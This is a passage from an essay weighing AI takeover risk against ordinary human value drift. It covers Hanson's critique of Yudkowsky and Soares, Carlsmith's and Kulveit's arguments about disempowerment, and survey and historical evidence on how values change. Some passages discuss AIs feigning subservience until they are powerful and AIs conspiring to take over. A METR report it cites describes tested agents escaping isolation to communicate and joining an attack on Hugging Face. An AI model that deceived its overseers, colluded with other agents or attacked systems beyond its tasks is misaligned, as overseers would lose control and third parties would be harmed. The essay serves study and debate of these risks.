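3. Good behaviour in training therefore doesn't reveal which wants the AI has.
4. A much more powerful AI will have options that never came up in training, and different wants will then lead to different actions.
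5. Few of the things it might want are easiest to get in a world full of living, free people.

Yudkowsky and Soares support step 5 by comparing human happiness to the odd custom of keeping a large prime number of stones in every home. Most alien species would probably not choose to live that way, even if they could arrange everything as they liked. They argue that most powerful AIs would likewise not choose a future full of happy people. In a passage Hanson quotes, they call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

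Falk Lieder, commenting on a repost of Hanson's review, disputed the claim that nobody could have foreseen a taste for ice cream. Animals can't check directly whether food will help them survive, so they evolve detectors for a few features that usually go with nourishment, and anything new with those features will trigger the detectors too. If engineers can predict similar mistakes in AI, they might prevent them or keep AI out of situations where those mistakes would matter. Erich Grunewald replied that this explains ice cream but not poetry, chess or monasticism, which nobody could have derived from natural selection.

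Grunewald's examples make human wants look unpredictable, but the wants in them are harmless. A mother who does not know whether her son will take up chess or enter a monastery does not fear for her life. An AI's unknown wants are dangerous only if the AI is powerful enough to ignore people and does not care what happens to them.

### Hanson's reply and his three doubts

Hanson objected that this reasoning proves too much, since it condemns any changed descendants and would require people to stop any large group of them from ever existing. He added that the same reasoning implies that neither these descendants nor we will be happy, so it is hard to see why anyone should care which group survives.

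If these conclusions are absurd, at least one of the assumptions behind them must be wrong. Hanson doubted three of them. He saw no reason to think joy and happiness are rare among possible minds. He thought a creature's past training or selection tells us at least something about what it will want later. And he questioned whether all our influence over AI has to come at the start, since people might spend a long time watching how AIs behave and rewarding the behaviour they like.

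The doubt about joy affects how much a world of AIs would be worth, but not how bad it would be for anyone the AIs might kill. The doubt about prediction is reasonable, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument can hold even if we learn something from training, just as someone can know a lot about aircraft and still refuse to board an untested one.

Hanson's doubt about early influence matters more. Another comment on the repost quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who argues that AI is still domesticated in the way dogs are. Breeders made dogs friendly by controlling which of them had puppies, and people still decide which AI systems to develop and release. If that lasts, developers can correct many mistakes. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to act subservient while it is "young and dumb" and to stop once it is powerful enough, whereas dog breeders never had to worry that a puppy was behaving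 well just so it would be allowed to breed.

Another way to answer Hanson is to find a relevant difference between AIs and human descendants. Some people suggested to him that human desires are less pliable than an AI's. Hanson saw much less difference, because culture makes people quite pliable, and he suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares treat culture as minor compared with DNA. Their online supplement *Human Values Are Contingent* acknowledges that culture helped to shape human values, but it also argues that AIs work fundamentally differently from people. A robot arm works without the blood that a human arm needs, and an AI might similarly write a kind letter without anything like the affection that would lead a person to write one. Our great-grandchildren, however, will write their letters with brains much like ours.

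### Whether biology keeps human values within bounds

Hanson had already discussed this possible difference in his recorded conversations, which Lantz paraphrased. Like Garfinkel, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggested that biology might limit human values but not an AI's. She thought that the ways people get what they want change a great deal, while core values such as experiencing happiness change much less.

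Hanson replied that ancient people cared little about happiness compared with us. He also doubted that anyone can tell which values are core. People don't know, he said, whether they want profits in order to be liked or the reverse. Someone might accept losing a favourite song as long as people still enjoyed hip hop, losing hip hop as long as they still enjoyed music, and even losing music if some other difficult and expressive art replaced it. Hanson could find no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answered that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value.

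Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine, though not delighted, if a civilisation with the values of China in 2000 BC spread across the galaxy. He thought the same of most past human civilisations, and attributed this to the way biological humans work.

His examples support the view that human values vary only within limits, because cultures that had almost no contact with one another all produced worlds he could accept. People in all of those cultures got hungry, spent years raising helpless children and grew old. The examples are therefore a good reason to expect people with ordinary bodies to stay within a similar range over the next few centuries, but they don't help predict the values of AIs, which share none of these traits.

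Hanson told Aaronson that anyone who fears AI in particular must believe that some core would keep our other descendants within bounds, whatever technology they used. He offered a world of ems as a counterexample, because he saw no obvious limit to how strange it could become. But ems have no bodies to feed or children to nurse, so a biological limit would not constrain them. If Grace and Mowshowitz are right, the important difference is between people with roughly our biology and everyone else. Opponents of AI who rely on this difference should also worry about uploading, and about genetic changes that alter human motivation deeply enough.

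Hanson's better reply is that AIs start out close to us, because people make them in their own image. He pointed out that ChatGPT cares about *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*, and Grace answered that it can briefly pretend to. Hanson didn't think pretence was a problem, because adults pressure children to act as though they share adult values, and eventually the children do. But children are born wanting company and approval, and nobody knows whether the same pressure gives an AI the same values or only the ability to act as if it had them. Shared biology makes it more likely that human descendants will keep values we recognise, but it doesn't show that AIs won't.

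### Killing and dispossession

Lantz suggested that people who fear AI could tell Hanson that they are worried about catastrophes, not drift in values. He compared catastrophes to rocks in front of a canoe, and the values of our remote descendants to distant shores. Travellers who don't know where they want to land still have good reason to steer around the rocks.

Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* likewise separates two fears. One is that AIs will murder people, steal from them or overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs' values will shape the future and leave it almost worthless. Ordinary value drift could also leave the future almost worthless, without any murder, theft or coup. For example, everybody's grandchildren could grow up to despise what their grandparents loved, without killing or robbing them.

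In practice, change has often been more violent than that. Farming spread partly because farmers took land from foragers by force. Hanson can fairly say that human descendants might also kill or rob people weaker than themselves. But we can condemn the farmers too, and being killed is bad for someone whether or not the killers' values are new. As Aaronson told Hanson, wanting your own group to dominate is very different from wanting it to survive, and far more people, including moral philosophers, would accept the second.

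Hanson thinks people who fear being killed by AI should pay more attention to law than to values. Someone moving to a foreign country wants to know whether it has stable courts and respects property, and doesn't need to ask whether the locals share her values. Large companies don't share our values either, he argued, and law and competition restrain them. Aaronson replied that a Jewish family thinking of moving back to Europe in the 1930s would have been unwise to look only at the current laws, and that companies consist of people we can blame and punish. Hanson answered that there are many known ways to hold AIs accountable too.

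Courts can punish a company because the state is stronger than it is. Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too readily that laws against murder will still work if AIs have most of the hard power. He also thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that AIs will fit into the human economy to the claim that they will have values like ours.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson by arguing that AIs might not unite against us. Clever people could unite to defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. An AI planning a violent takeover would need accomplices, and each one it approached might expose the plan. Another reader replied that this argument assumes many AIs are reliably on our side.

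Recent evidence about how AIs cooperate and behave is worrying but limited. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions an earlier report that documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. These findings are evidence against assuming that AIs will follow human rules because people trained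 them for human jobs, or that separate AIs will be unable to conspire. They don't show that the agents had alien ultimate aims. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test would score them, and many were facing tasks that turned out to be impossible. METR also warned that its records were incomplete and that it had relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to analyse them. The 44 cases don't show how often agents misbehave, since there is no count of the times they behaved well.

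### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose control of the world without any attack. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, markets and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. The first is that people openly steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and campaigning. The second is that these systems can't function without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to cooperate. The researchers think the second reason may matter more, although it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on people in this way.

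The economy is their clearest example. Consumers can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and consumers have money mainly because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at about 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of output. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. If AI can do nearly every kind of mental work better and more cheaply, there may be little other work for people to move to. Most people would then lose their main income, and with it most of their influence over what the economy produces.

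Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the view that this dependence helped bring about mass education and the vote. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined everyone who believed it would eventually run out of believers, which put a rough limit on the damage it could do. If AIs could keep an ideology going by themselves, that limit would disappear.

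As in the futures Assadi describes, competition could bring this about without anyone wanting it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. People could try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from AI could spend some of their profits on lobbying and persuasion, so losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep influence in the others. Aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough, because owners whose AIs follow instructions perfectly could still collectively put everyone out of work.

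Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences for their art than ever, but little influence over the states around them.

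Relative disempowerment can become absolute. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while humans' share of income falls from 100% to 20%. The average person's income doubles, but the amount of land stays the same. If humans and AIs spend the same fraction of their incomes on land, humans will be able to afford only a fifth of it. They might have excellent entertainment and cheap medicine but still struggle to pay for somewhere to live or grow food.

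This argument doesn't depend on a preference for the status quo. Kulveit and colleagues explicitly do not claim that present institutions are just or fully satisfy people. Someone who accepts their account can want ordinary people to have much more influence than they have now, so she passes the reversal test as easily as Sandel does.

Ordinary value drift does not do the same damage either. Past governments have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. But even the worst of them needed people to work and fight, which left their subjects with some influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such systems eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic human needs. A future government whose values appalled us would still face that pressure if it relied on human workers, but not if it relied on machines.

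Garfinkel doubts that humanity ever controlled its future, but he also saw that people could lose control over their own lives, so his doubt is less of a problem for this argument than it may seem. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, people can have control at one level and lack it at another, and they can lose it even if no AI gains it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose control over both their everyday lives and history.

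It is less certain that human influence would collapse if human labour lost its value. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote and because younger people love them and expect to grow old too. But pensioners have working relatives whom the state needs, and nobody knows how well their protection would hold up if no one's labour were needed.

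*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while humans are losing power. That assumption needs a defence, because hundreds of millions of people losing their incomes would probably resist, and riots, bans or an economic crisis could slow AI down. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that the losses might be slow and comfortable enough to prevent a revolt until it was too late. They call the danger a substantial risk and add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

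### If human drift would be just as bad

Hanson could accept that all these dangers are real and still complain that people fear AIs more than they fear future humans. Carlsmith reconstructs the complaint in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans, because they expect AIs to be more likely to murder, steal and seize power, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
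2. AIs are not in fact more likely to do or have either.
3. So the greater fear of AIs is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

The whole argument depends on step 2, which Hanson defends by arguing that AIs will resemble us more than people expect and that future humans will resemble us less.

Carlsmith thinks Hanson has not done enough to support the first claim. He finds the second more interesting, and asks what would follow if it were completely true. Suppose that without AI, human values would drift until our descendants cared only about something pointless, such as making paperclips. Someone who wants the future to be good would then have reason to influence the values of future humans as well as those of AIs, and no reason to worry less about either.

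Hanson usually responds that we should be glad the ancient Greeks didn't manage to control our values. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost everyone is glad to have been created with their own values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad we hadn't interfered. He would ask instead whether the Greeks, if they understood everything, would be glad they had left our values alone. Aristotle might be, if someone could convince him that slavery is wrong. But Hanson denies that reason has had much to do with changes in values, and seems to think the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection. In that case, we should expect to be horrified by our own descendants if we leave their values alone as the Greeks left ours.

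This rebuts the argument that we should accept AI because human drift would be equally bad, but not the view that neither kind of change would be bad, which Hanson sometimes seems to hold. He told Mowshowitz that he found such value judgements very hard to make, although even he would be disappointed by a universe of vast uniformity.

Carlsmith recognises that his reply also has the uncomfortable consequence of seeming to give each generation a reason to control the next, and each person a reason to control everybody else.

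### When other people look dangerous too

Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, meaning that a future could lose nearly all its worth if the beings in charge lacked just one human value. If they never got bored, for example, they might repeat a single perfect experience forever. If they didn't care about contact with reality, they might put everyone in a pleasant simulation.

Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be happy with futures like these. By Yudkowsky's standards, those friends could be as dangerous as an AI that turns the galaxy into paperclips. Similar problems arise between people who agree about nearly everything in ordinary life. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would give painkillers to a hospital, but with unlimited power, the classical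 utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarian would leave it empty.

The general worry is that two goals can lead to the same actions when people have few options and very different ones when they have many. Someone who takes this worry far enough will trust nobody else with the future, and can't even trust herself next year, since a book or a love affair may have changed her slightly by then. Carlsmith does not hold this view, but he thinks some common assumptions about AI risk lead towards it.

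How far they lead depends on what kind of difference is involved. Suppose a good future needs both happiness and variety, and that its value is the amount of one multiplied by the amount of the other. A society has 100 units of effort to divide between them. An even split gives 50 × 50, or 2,500. Somebody who cares somewhat more about happiness might choose 60 and 40, which gives 2,400, a loss of only 4 percent. Somebody who doesn't care about variety at all will put all 100 units into happiness, and the result will be worth nothing. Small differences in emphasis are nearly harmless here, and omissions are fatal. Carlsmith credits Grace with a similar observation, that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of small difference. (If the two amounts were added instead of multiplied, even the omission would cost nothing.)

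People disagree a great deal about how much weight to give different values. Fewer leave out a value that everyone else considers essential, though Carlsmith's friends show that it happens. An AI with a different history and no body may be more likely to leave one out, which would justify fearing it more than a stranger. But nobody has measured these probabilities. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would create a much better future than one full of paperclips if they were in charge.

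He also thinks that much of the problem comes from assuming an AI would have unlimited power. Human societies have never depended on everyone having the same goals, because checks and balances let people live together without knowing what their neighbours would do with unlimited power. On this view, alignment is partly a problem about the balance of power. But replacing one all-powerful AI with several rivals would not solve it. If one had the goal of making staples and another had the goal of making thumbtacks, they might strike a bargain that left no room for humans.

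A commenter on the essay also objected that if adding powerful beings who don't share our values is bad for us, then ordinary population growth is bad for us too, because other humans don't share our values either. Yet few people would be better off if the world had 800 million people instead of 8 billion, even though each would have ten times the share of power. The commenter doubted that adding 72 billion AIs of human ability, or 8 billion AIs each nine times as powerful as a human, would be worse for us. In either case, humans would go from having all the power to having a tenth of it, as the original 800 million would if the world's population grew to 8 billion.

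This is a good objection to the idea that every newcomer with different values makes us worse off. Newcomers also trade, invent and cure diseases, and a tenth of a large economy can be worth more than the whole of a small one. But the commenter allowed that things could go very badly if the AIs were warlike, poorly integrated into our culture or inclined to unite against us. Population growth is also reassuring for reasons that may not apply to AI. New humans arrive as babies, spend years learning from the people already here, and never become much stronger than everyone else. The economy and the state still depend on human beings, however many are born.

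### Tolerance and its limits

In Carlsmith's view, liberal societies already have a way to live with people whose values differ. They protect boundaries such as bodies, homes and property, and mostly leave people alone within them. He imagines people who are kind, cooperative and carefully law-abiding, but who spend their spare money on paperclips, which they store in their garages or, if they are rich, in warehouses. On this view, a liberal has no more reason to interfere with them than with neighbours who collect stamps, listen to noise music or watch bad television.

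Now suppose the collectors are unusually clever and hard-working. They make everyone richer, and they come to own most of the world without cheating anybody. They will always respect other people's rights, and everyone else will keep a home and a very large garden. But nearly all the resources of distant galaxies will become paperclips.

Carlsmith thinks that using an unclaimed galaxy for something silly would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from murder. People may use force to stop somebody who is breaking into their homes to kill them. They may compete with somebody who wants to waste an unclaimed galaxy, but they have much less justification for using violence to stop him. If every difference in values justified force, peace would require everybody to have the same values.

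Carlsmith would extend some of this tolerance to AIs. Yudkowsky once proposed that a sufficiently advanced and well-aligned AI should do what all existing humans would want if they were wiser and better informed. Carlsmith asks why only humans should count if, by then, people already share the world with AIs whose interests matter morally. Excluding them just because they are not human would be speciesism, and if differing values were the reason, many humans would have to be excluded too.

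Carlsmith's distinction limits what opponents of a posthuman transition may do to prevent it. The danger of killing or theft could justify strong defensive measures, but a dislike of what peaceful successors might do with the stars would justify much less. The distinction also allows AIs to want many strange things, provided they leave other people alone.

Carlsmith's paperclip collectors are reassuring only because he stipulates that they will keep obeying the law after they own nearly everything. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that anyone could count on this. Once the collectors no longer needed their neighbours as workers, customers or soldiers, the neighbours would keep their large gardens only through the collectors' goodwill. Carlsmith agrees that liberalism needs hard power to defend itself. People who hope to live alongside much stronger AIs would therefore have to secure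 some of that power while the AIs' makers and owners still needed them.

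## How far human values have changed, and whether people endorsed the change

Hanson expects human values to change enormously with or without AI, while Grace and Mowshowitz expect the values of people with ordinary bodies to stay within a recognisable range. Surveys that repeat the same questions in many countries go back only about forty years, so testing these expectations over longer periods requires anthropology and history.

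### Four decades of survey answers

Interviewers for the World Values Survey have asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981. In *World Value Drift*, Hanson summarised an analysis of answers to 40 of these questions from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part more than once. Overall, the average answers in different countries moved further apart, most of all on whether children should learn obedience and on whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified. If modern life pushed everyone towards the same values, these averages should have moved closer together.

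The share of Australians who included obedience among the qualities children should learn fell from 39 percent when interviewers first asked to 18 percent in the latest round. In Pakistan, the share rose from 32 to 49 percent, so the gap between the two countries grew from 7 points to 31.

Rising wealth, a common explanation for changes in values, can't be the whole explanation. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. The direction of causation is also unclear. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* contrasts two theories, one that Western countries became rich and then changed their values, and the other that they had to change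 their values before they could become rich. Garfinkel's view that values mostly follow technology and the economy is closer to the first.

The survey supports Hanson's claim that values keep changing and shows large changes within a lifetime. It fits less well with his later fear that the world's cultures have largely merged into one. An international elite might have converged while everyone else diverged, but most people don't belong to it.

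Some of the change may be in what people are willing to tell a stranger. Australians who disapprove of homosexuality, for example, may be less comfortable saying so today than they were in 1981. Countries also diverged more slowly in the later survey rounds. Forty years is too short to show whether such changes accumulate without limit or level off.

### Changed minds and new generations

In 1972, more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the organisers of the long-running General Social Survey dropped the question. Adults might have changed their minds, or they might have kept the old view until they died while their children grew up with a different one.

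Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tried to find out which process is more common. They used 183 questions that interviewers had put to the same people three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They compared two models of how a person arrives at an answer, *y*. In the "active updating" model, she starts from her previous answer and adds the effect of whatever has happened since, *v*:

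*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ.

Any change becomes her new starting point. In the "settled dispositions" model, she has a fixed tendency, *U*, and recent events affect only her current answer:

*y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ.

She may answer differently after a bad week or because she misread the question, but next time she will tend to return to *U*.

One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. That is evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample.

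Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on about 40 percent of the survey questions they studied. On most questions, less than 1 percent of people seemed to change their views permanently within two years, and the share never exceeded 5 percent. People had mostly settled their views about race, gender and the family by the age of 18. The most striking exception was gay rights, where adults changed their minds on all six questions. American opinion about marijuana also shifted considerably in recent years, but mainly because younger people replaced older ones.

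Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, argued that short studies make people's views look more stable than they are. Using six long-running panel studies, Lersch found strong evidence that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout their lives, although these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. Such change is compatible with the stability found in short studies. If 1 percent of people permanently change their view in each two-year period, a four-year study will barely detect it, but about 18 percent will have changed after forty years.

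Comparing people of different ages is less informative. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025) describes how basic values differ by age among 80,814 people, but a seventy-year-old may differ from a twenty-year-old because she is older or because she grew up in a different era.

Whether people endorsed a change in values depends partly on whether they changed their minds or were replaced by a new generation. When adults who opposed gay marriage come to accept it, that is at least some evidence that people with the old values can accept the new ones. But people who keep the old values until they die never consent to the change. They might have accepted the new values if they had known more or thought harder, but no survey has measured this.

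These results also complicate Hanson's picture of how values change. In the conversations that Lantz paraphrased, Hanson held that people tend to go along with their world as it changes. Societies do, but most adults seem to change their own values very little. Mainly the young adopt the values of a changed world, perhaps because they never knew the old one.

### Expecting to stay the same

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) found that people of all ages think they have changed a lot but will not change much more. In one study, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten basic values, such as success, security and pleasure. Some then rated them as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. Forty-year-olds, for example, remembered more change since they were thirty than thirty-year-olds expected by the time they were forty.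 The gap was smaller among older people but remained among those over fifty.

Christian Jarrett objected in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* (2013) that the researchers had relied on people's memories instead of data on actual change. Perhaps the thirty-year-olds predicted correctly and the forty-year-olds exaggerated how much they had changed.

Quoidbach and colleagues compared the personality change that people remembered and predicted with the change measured in a separate sample of 3,808 adults, who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On their measure of similarity, where higher numbers mean less change, the figure was 0.52 for measured change, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. So people remembered about the right amount of change and predicted too little.

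They made no such check for values, and Jarrett's objection is stronger here. If Kiley and Vaisey are right that adults rarely change their views permanently, some of the forty-year-olds probably did exaggerate how much they had changed. A man who was always fairly selfish, for example, might remember having been much worse.

Newer research, too, has mostly been about personality. Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. They compared the answers with data on 166,971 people from eight long-running studies. According to Silicon Canals, people had a rough sense of which characteristics change most but underestimated the change in all five main personality traits. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* defends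 some predictions of stability. Young adults who expected their openness to experience to stay about the same had good reason to, because earlier research had found that openness rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age.

This evidence gives people some reason to distrust the feeling that their values have settled for good. It doesn't show how much those values will change, and a society's values can change greatly even if everyone in it correctly expects their own to stay the same.

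### Morals that appear almost everywhere

Values could keep changing for thousands of years and still have something in common. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for morals that all societies share. They searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, which earlier researchers had selected to represent every major region of the world. They focused on seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

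They collected 3,460 relevant paragraphs, which yielded 962 observations about whether people considered one of these behaviours good or bad. In 961 of them, people considered it good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, among whom a person could win admiration for fearlessness by stealing openly. Even so, seven other paragraphs showed that the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

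The result is less sweeping than 961 out of 962 suggests. The average society provided evidence about only 4.4 of the seven behaviours, so more than a third of the possible cases had no evidence either way. The researchers counted a passing mention of "family loyalty" as approval. An independent reader, who did not know what they hoped to find, agreed with them only moderately about which paragraphs showed approval, and poorly about dividing resources. They resolved these differences by discussion. But one reader never saw approval where another saw disapproval, so careless reading is unlikely to have hidden many counterexamples.

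The research is good evidence against the idea that human values could be anything. It compares places more than periods, since half of the sources date from 1967 or later. But the archive includes small hunter-gatherer bands, kingdoms and modern states, whose ways of life differ about as much as those of people in different ages. Curry and colleagues explain the shared morals as solutions to the problems people face whenever they have to cooperate. If that is right, other beings that depended on one another might develop similar rules, though perhaps only for dealing with one another.

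Shared morals also allow much that we would find appalling. The researchers' guide for classifying paragraphs describes respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". A society can honour loyalty, courage and fair dealing and still enslave its neighbours, because the seven morals don't determine who is entitled to their benefits. They also don't determine what to do when morals conflict. A woman who refuses to marry the man her father has chosen may value her family as much as her father does, but give it less weight against her own happiness.

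### What a visitor from the past would accept

Mowshowitz suggested to Hanson that an ordinary ancient Greek or Egyptian who came to live in our world would see a lot of good in it once the shock wore off. Hanson wanted to separate gains in power from changes in values. Almost anyone would welcome better houses and less disease, but they might not welcome our attitudes. Mowshowitz expected that, on reflection, most people from the ancient world would accept most of our attitudes too, and gave the rejection of slavery as an example.

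Hanson replied with a list of changes he thought the visitors would dislike. Modern people have abandoned the visitors' gods and family lineages, treat elders with less respect, and talk back to authority. They are more self-indulgent and promiscuous, and they care more about romance than about devotion to family. Many visitors would also object to the way we command and destroy nature.

Mowshowitz thought that most of these old values were ways of keeping ancient societies prosperous and orderly. Someone who worshipped Apollo for something in return would have no reason to continue if worship brought no benefit. Hanson answered that most people did not think of marriage, war or death in such practical terms.

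Both replies seem right about different people. A farmer who sacrifices a goat for better weather will lose interest when he learns what causes rain. A daughter who leaves food at her father's tomb because she loves and honours him need not hold any such mistaken belief. Curry and colleagues found that respect for elders and chiefs was one of the seven morals people approved of wherever there was evidence. A visitor who had held this value all his life would probably not give it up on learning that modern teenagers do without it.

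Comparing Pakistanis and Australians today partly tests Mowshowitz's claim. Many Pakistanis know far more about life in Australia than an ancient Greek could learn in a month, and some have relatives there. Yet Pakistanis emphasize children's obedience more than they used to, while Australians emphasize it less. Knowing about modern Western values is evidently not enough to make people accept them. A defender of Mowshowitz could say that knowing about a way of life isn't the same as reflecting on it, but then nobody has run the test his claim requires.

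Aaronson proposed giving the visitor more time to adjust. He mentioned a book by Rebecca Goldstein in which Plato turns up in the present and immediately takes modern values for granted. He found this implausible, but thought our world might seem ordinary to Plato after ten years. Hanson added that many people would expect Plato to come to share our opinions only because he is human, and would not expect the same of a mind that had a very different starting point.

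But someone's values can change over ten years without his having a reason to change them. Suppose a modern woman had to spend ten years in ancient Athens and gradually came to see slavery as ordinary. We would say she had got used to it, and wouldn't treat her new opinion as evidence that slavery was acceptable. So we can't treat Plato's adjustment as endorsement merely because his values moved closer to ours.

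A stricter test is whether a visitor from the past would change his mind because he had discovered a mistake. He often could in the case of slavery. Aristotle defended it partly by claiming that some people are slaves by nature and benefit from having a master, and meeting descendants of slaves who run hospitals and governments could show him that he was wrong. Deference to elders doesn't depend on a comparable error, because a visitor could understand exactly how modern families work and still think that old people deserve better.

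Whether ancient Greeks would endorse modern values also depends on their position in their own society. Many were slaves, who would see the appeal of abolition without needing ten years to adjust. Hanson's list describes what a respectable head of a household would miss, but his daughter might welcome women's freedom to choose their own husbands.

Hanson's own history of values implies less overall change than his list does, because it includes a partial reversal. He thinks that foragers became stricter and more obedient when they took up farming, and that wealth now allows people to go partly back. In his view, we still accept hierarchy at work, as farmers did, but our home lives are more like those of foragers, with art, travel and casual sex. If he is right, our attitudes might shock a forager less than they would shock a Greek farmer, even though the forager lived much earlier.

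### What ended slavery

Hanson also claimed that argument is a relatively weak cause of changes in values. The abolition of slavery is a good test of this, because campaigners argued for it at great length and it is the change people today most confidently consider an improvement.

People argued against slavery long before their arguments had much effect. In the fourth century, the bishop Gregory of Nyssa preached that nobody could rightly own a being made in God's image. Fourteen hundred years later, Britain was the leading slave-trading nation. Historians disagree about why Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed an act in 1833 to end slavery in most British colonies.

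Eric Williams gave an economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that slavery had helped to pay for British industry, but that by the time Britain abolished it, the sugar colonies were in decline and manufacturers no longer wanted to protect them. Hanson would predict much the same, that people would come to see slavery as wrong once it had become less useful to them.

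Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable and the colonies were still valuable when Parliament abolished the trade, so Britain gave up something that served its interests. If so, declining profits cannot explain abolition, and the hundreds of thousands of people who signed petitions against the slave trade look more important.

Other historians emphasise the role of the enslaved people themselves. C. L. R. James's *The Black Jacobins* (1938) recounts the revolt that began in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791 and led to the independence of Haiti. A large uprising in Jamaica took place less than two years before the act of 1833. The rebels needed no persuading that slavery was wrong, and their revolts made it more dangerous and expensive for other people to keep acting on the belief that it was right.

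In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown asked why Britons organised against slavery when they did, since many had disliked it for decades without doing anything. He argued that the American Revolution was a large part of the explanation. The war led Britons and Americans to accuse each other of hypocrisy about liberty, and losing it gave Britons a new reason to prove their virtue.

These explanations can all be partly true, and most of them support a modest version of Hanson's claim. Argument alone achieved little against slavery for more than a thousand years, but it seems to have mattered once politics, religion and revolt had made people ready to act on it. The American war did not determine which cause Britons took up, and without existing objections to slavery they might have proved their virtue in some other way.

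Persuasion was also far from complete. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, which suggests it did not expect them to give up their slaves out of conviction. More adults changed their minds in the recent shift in attitudes to gay rights, but Kiley and Vaisey note that this fits a theory in which the public follows shifts in elite opinion. They did not try to measure how much the arguments contributed.

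The cause of a change does not determine whether people would endorse it. If Williams is right, Britain abolished slavery largely because of sugar prices, but a former slave owner might still agree, after honest reflection, that abolition was right. A brilliant speech can also persuade people of something they would reject if they thought about it longer. So Hanson's claim about argument and Mowshowitz's claim about slavery could both be true.

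The history does count against the hope that reflection reliably guides change. If Brown is right, the movement against slavery depended partly on the outcome of a war. An improvement that people would endorse can be delayed for centuries, and presumably some never happen.

### Ends and means

Grace illustrated her distinction between means and core values with broccoli. She enjoys it but would not mind if her tastes changed, as long as she still had food she liked. If most historical change has been in means, human values may have changed much less than human customs.

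The surveys can't show whether people differ in their basic values or only in how they pursue them. Suppose a mother in Karachi says children should learn obedience because the traffic is dangerous, and a mother in Sydney says they should learn independence because employers want it. They answer differently, but both want their children to be safe and do well. A third mother might choose obedience because she thinks it is right in itself for the young to obey the old, and she would give the same answer as the mother in Karachi. Asking more questions would help only up to a point, since people often don't know which of their own aims are basic.

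Curry and colleagues' findings suggest that much about human values stays constant despite the variety, which supports Grace's view. But she can't treat every value that changed as merely a means to an end. Someone who honours his ancestors for their own sake differs about an end from someone who never thinks about them, and so do people who disagree about whether a foreigner's suffering matters.

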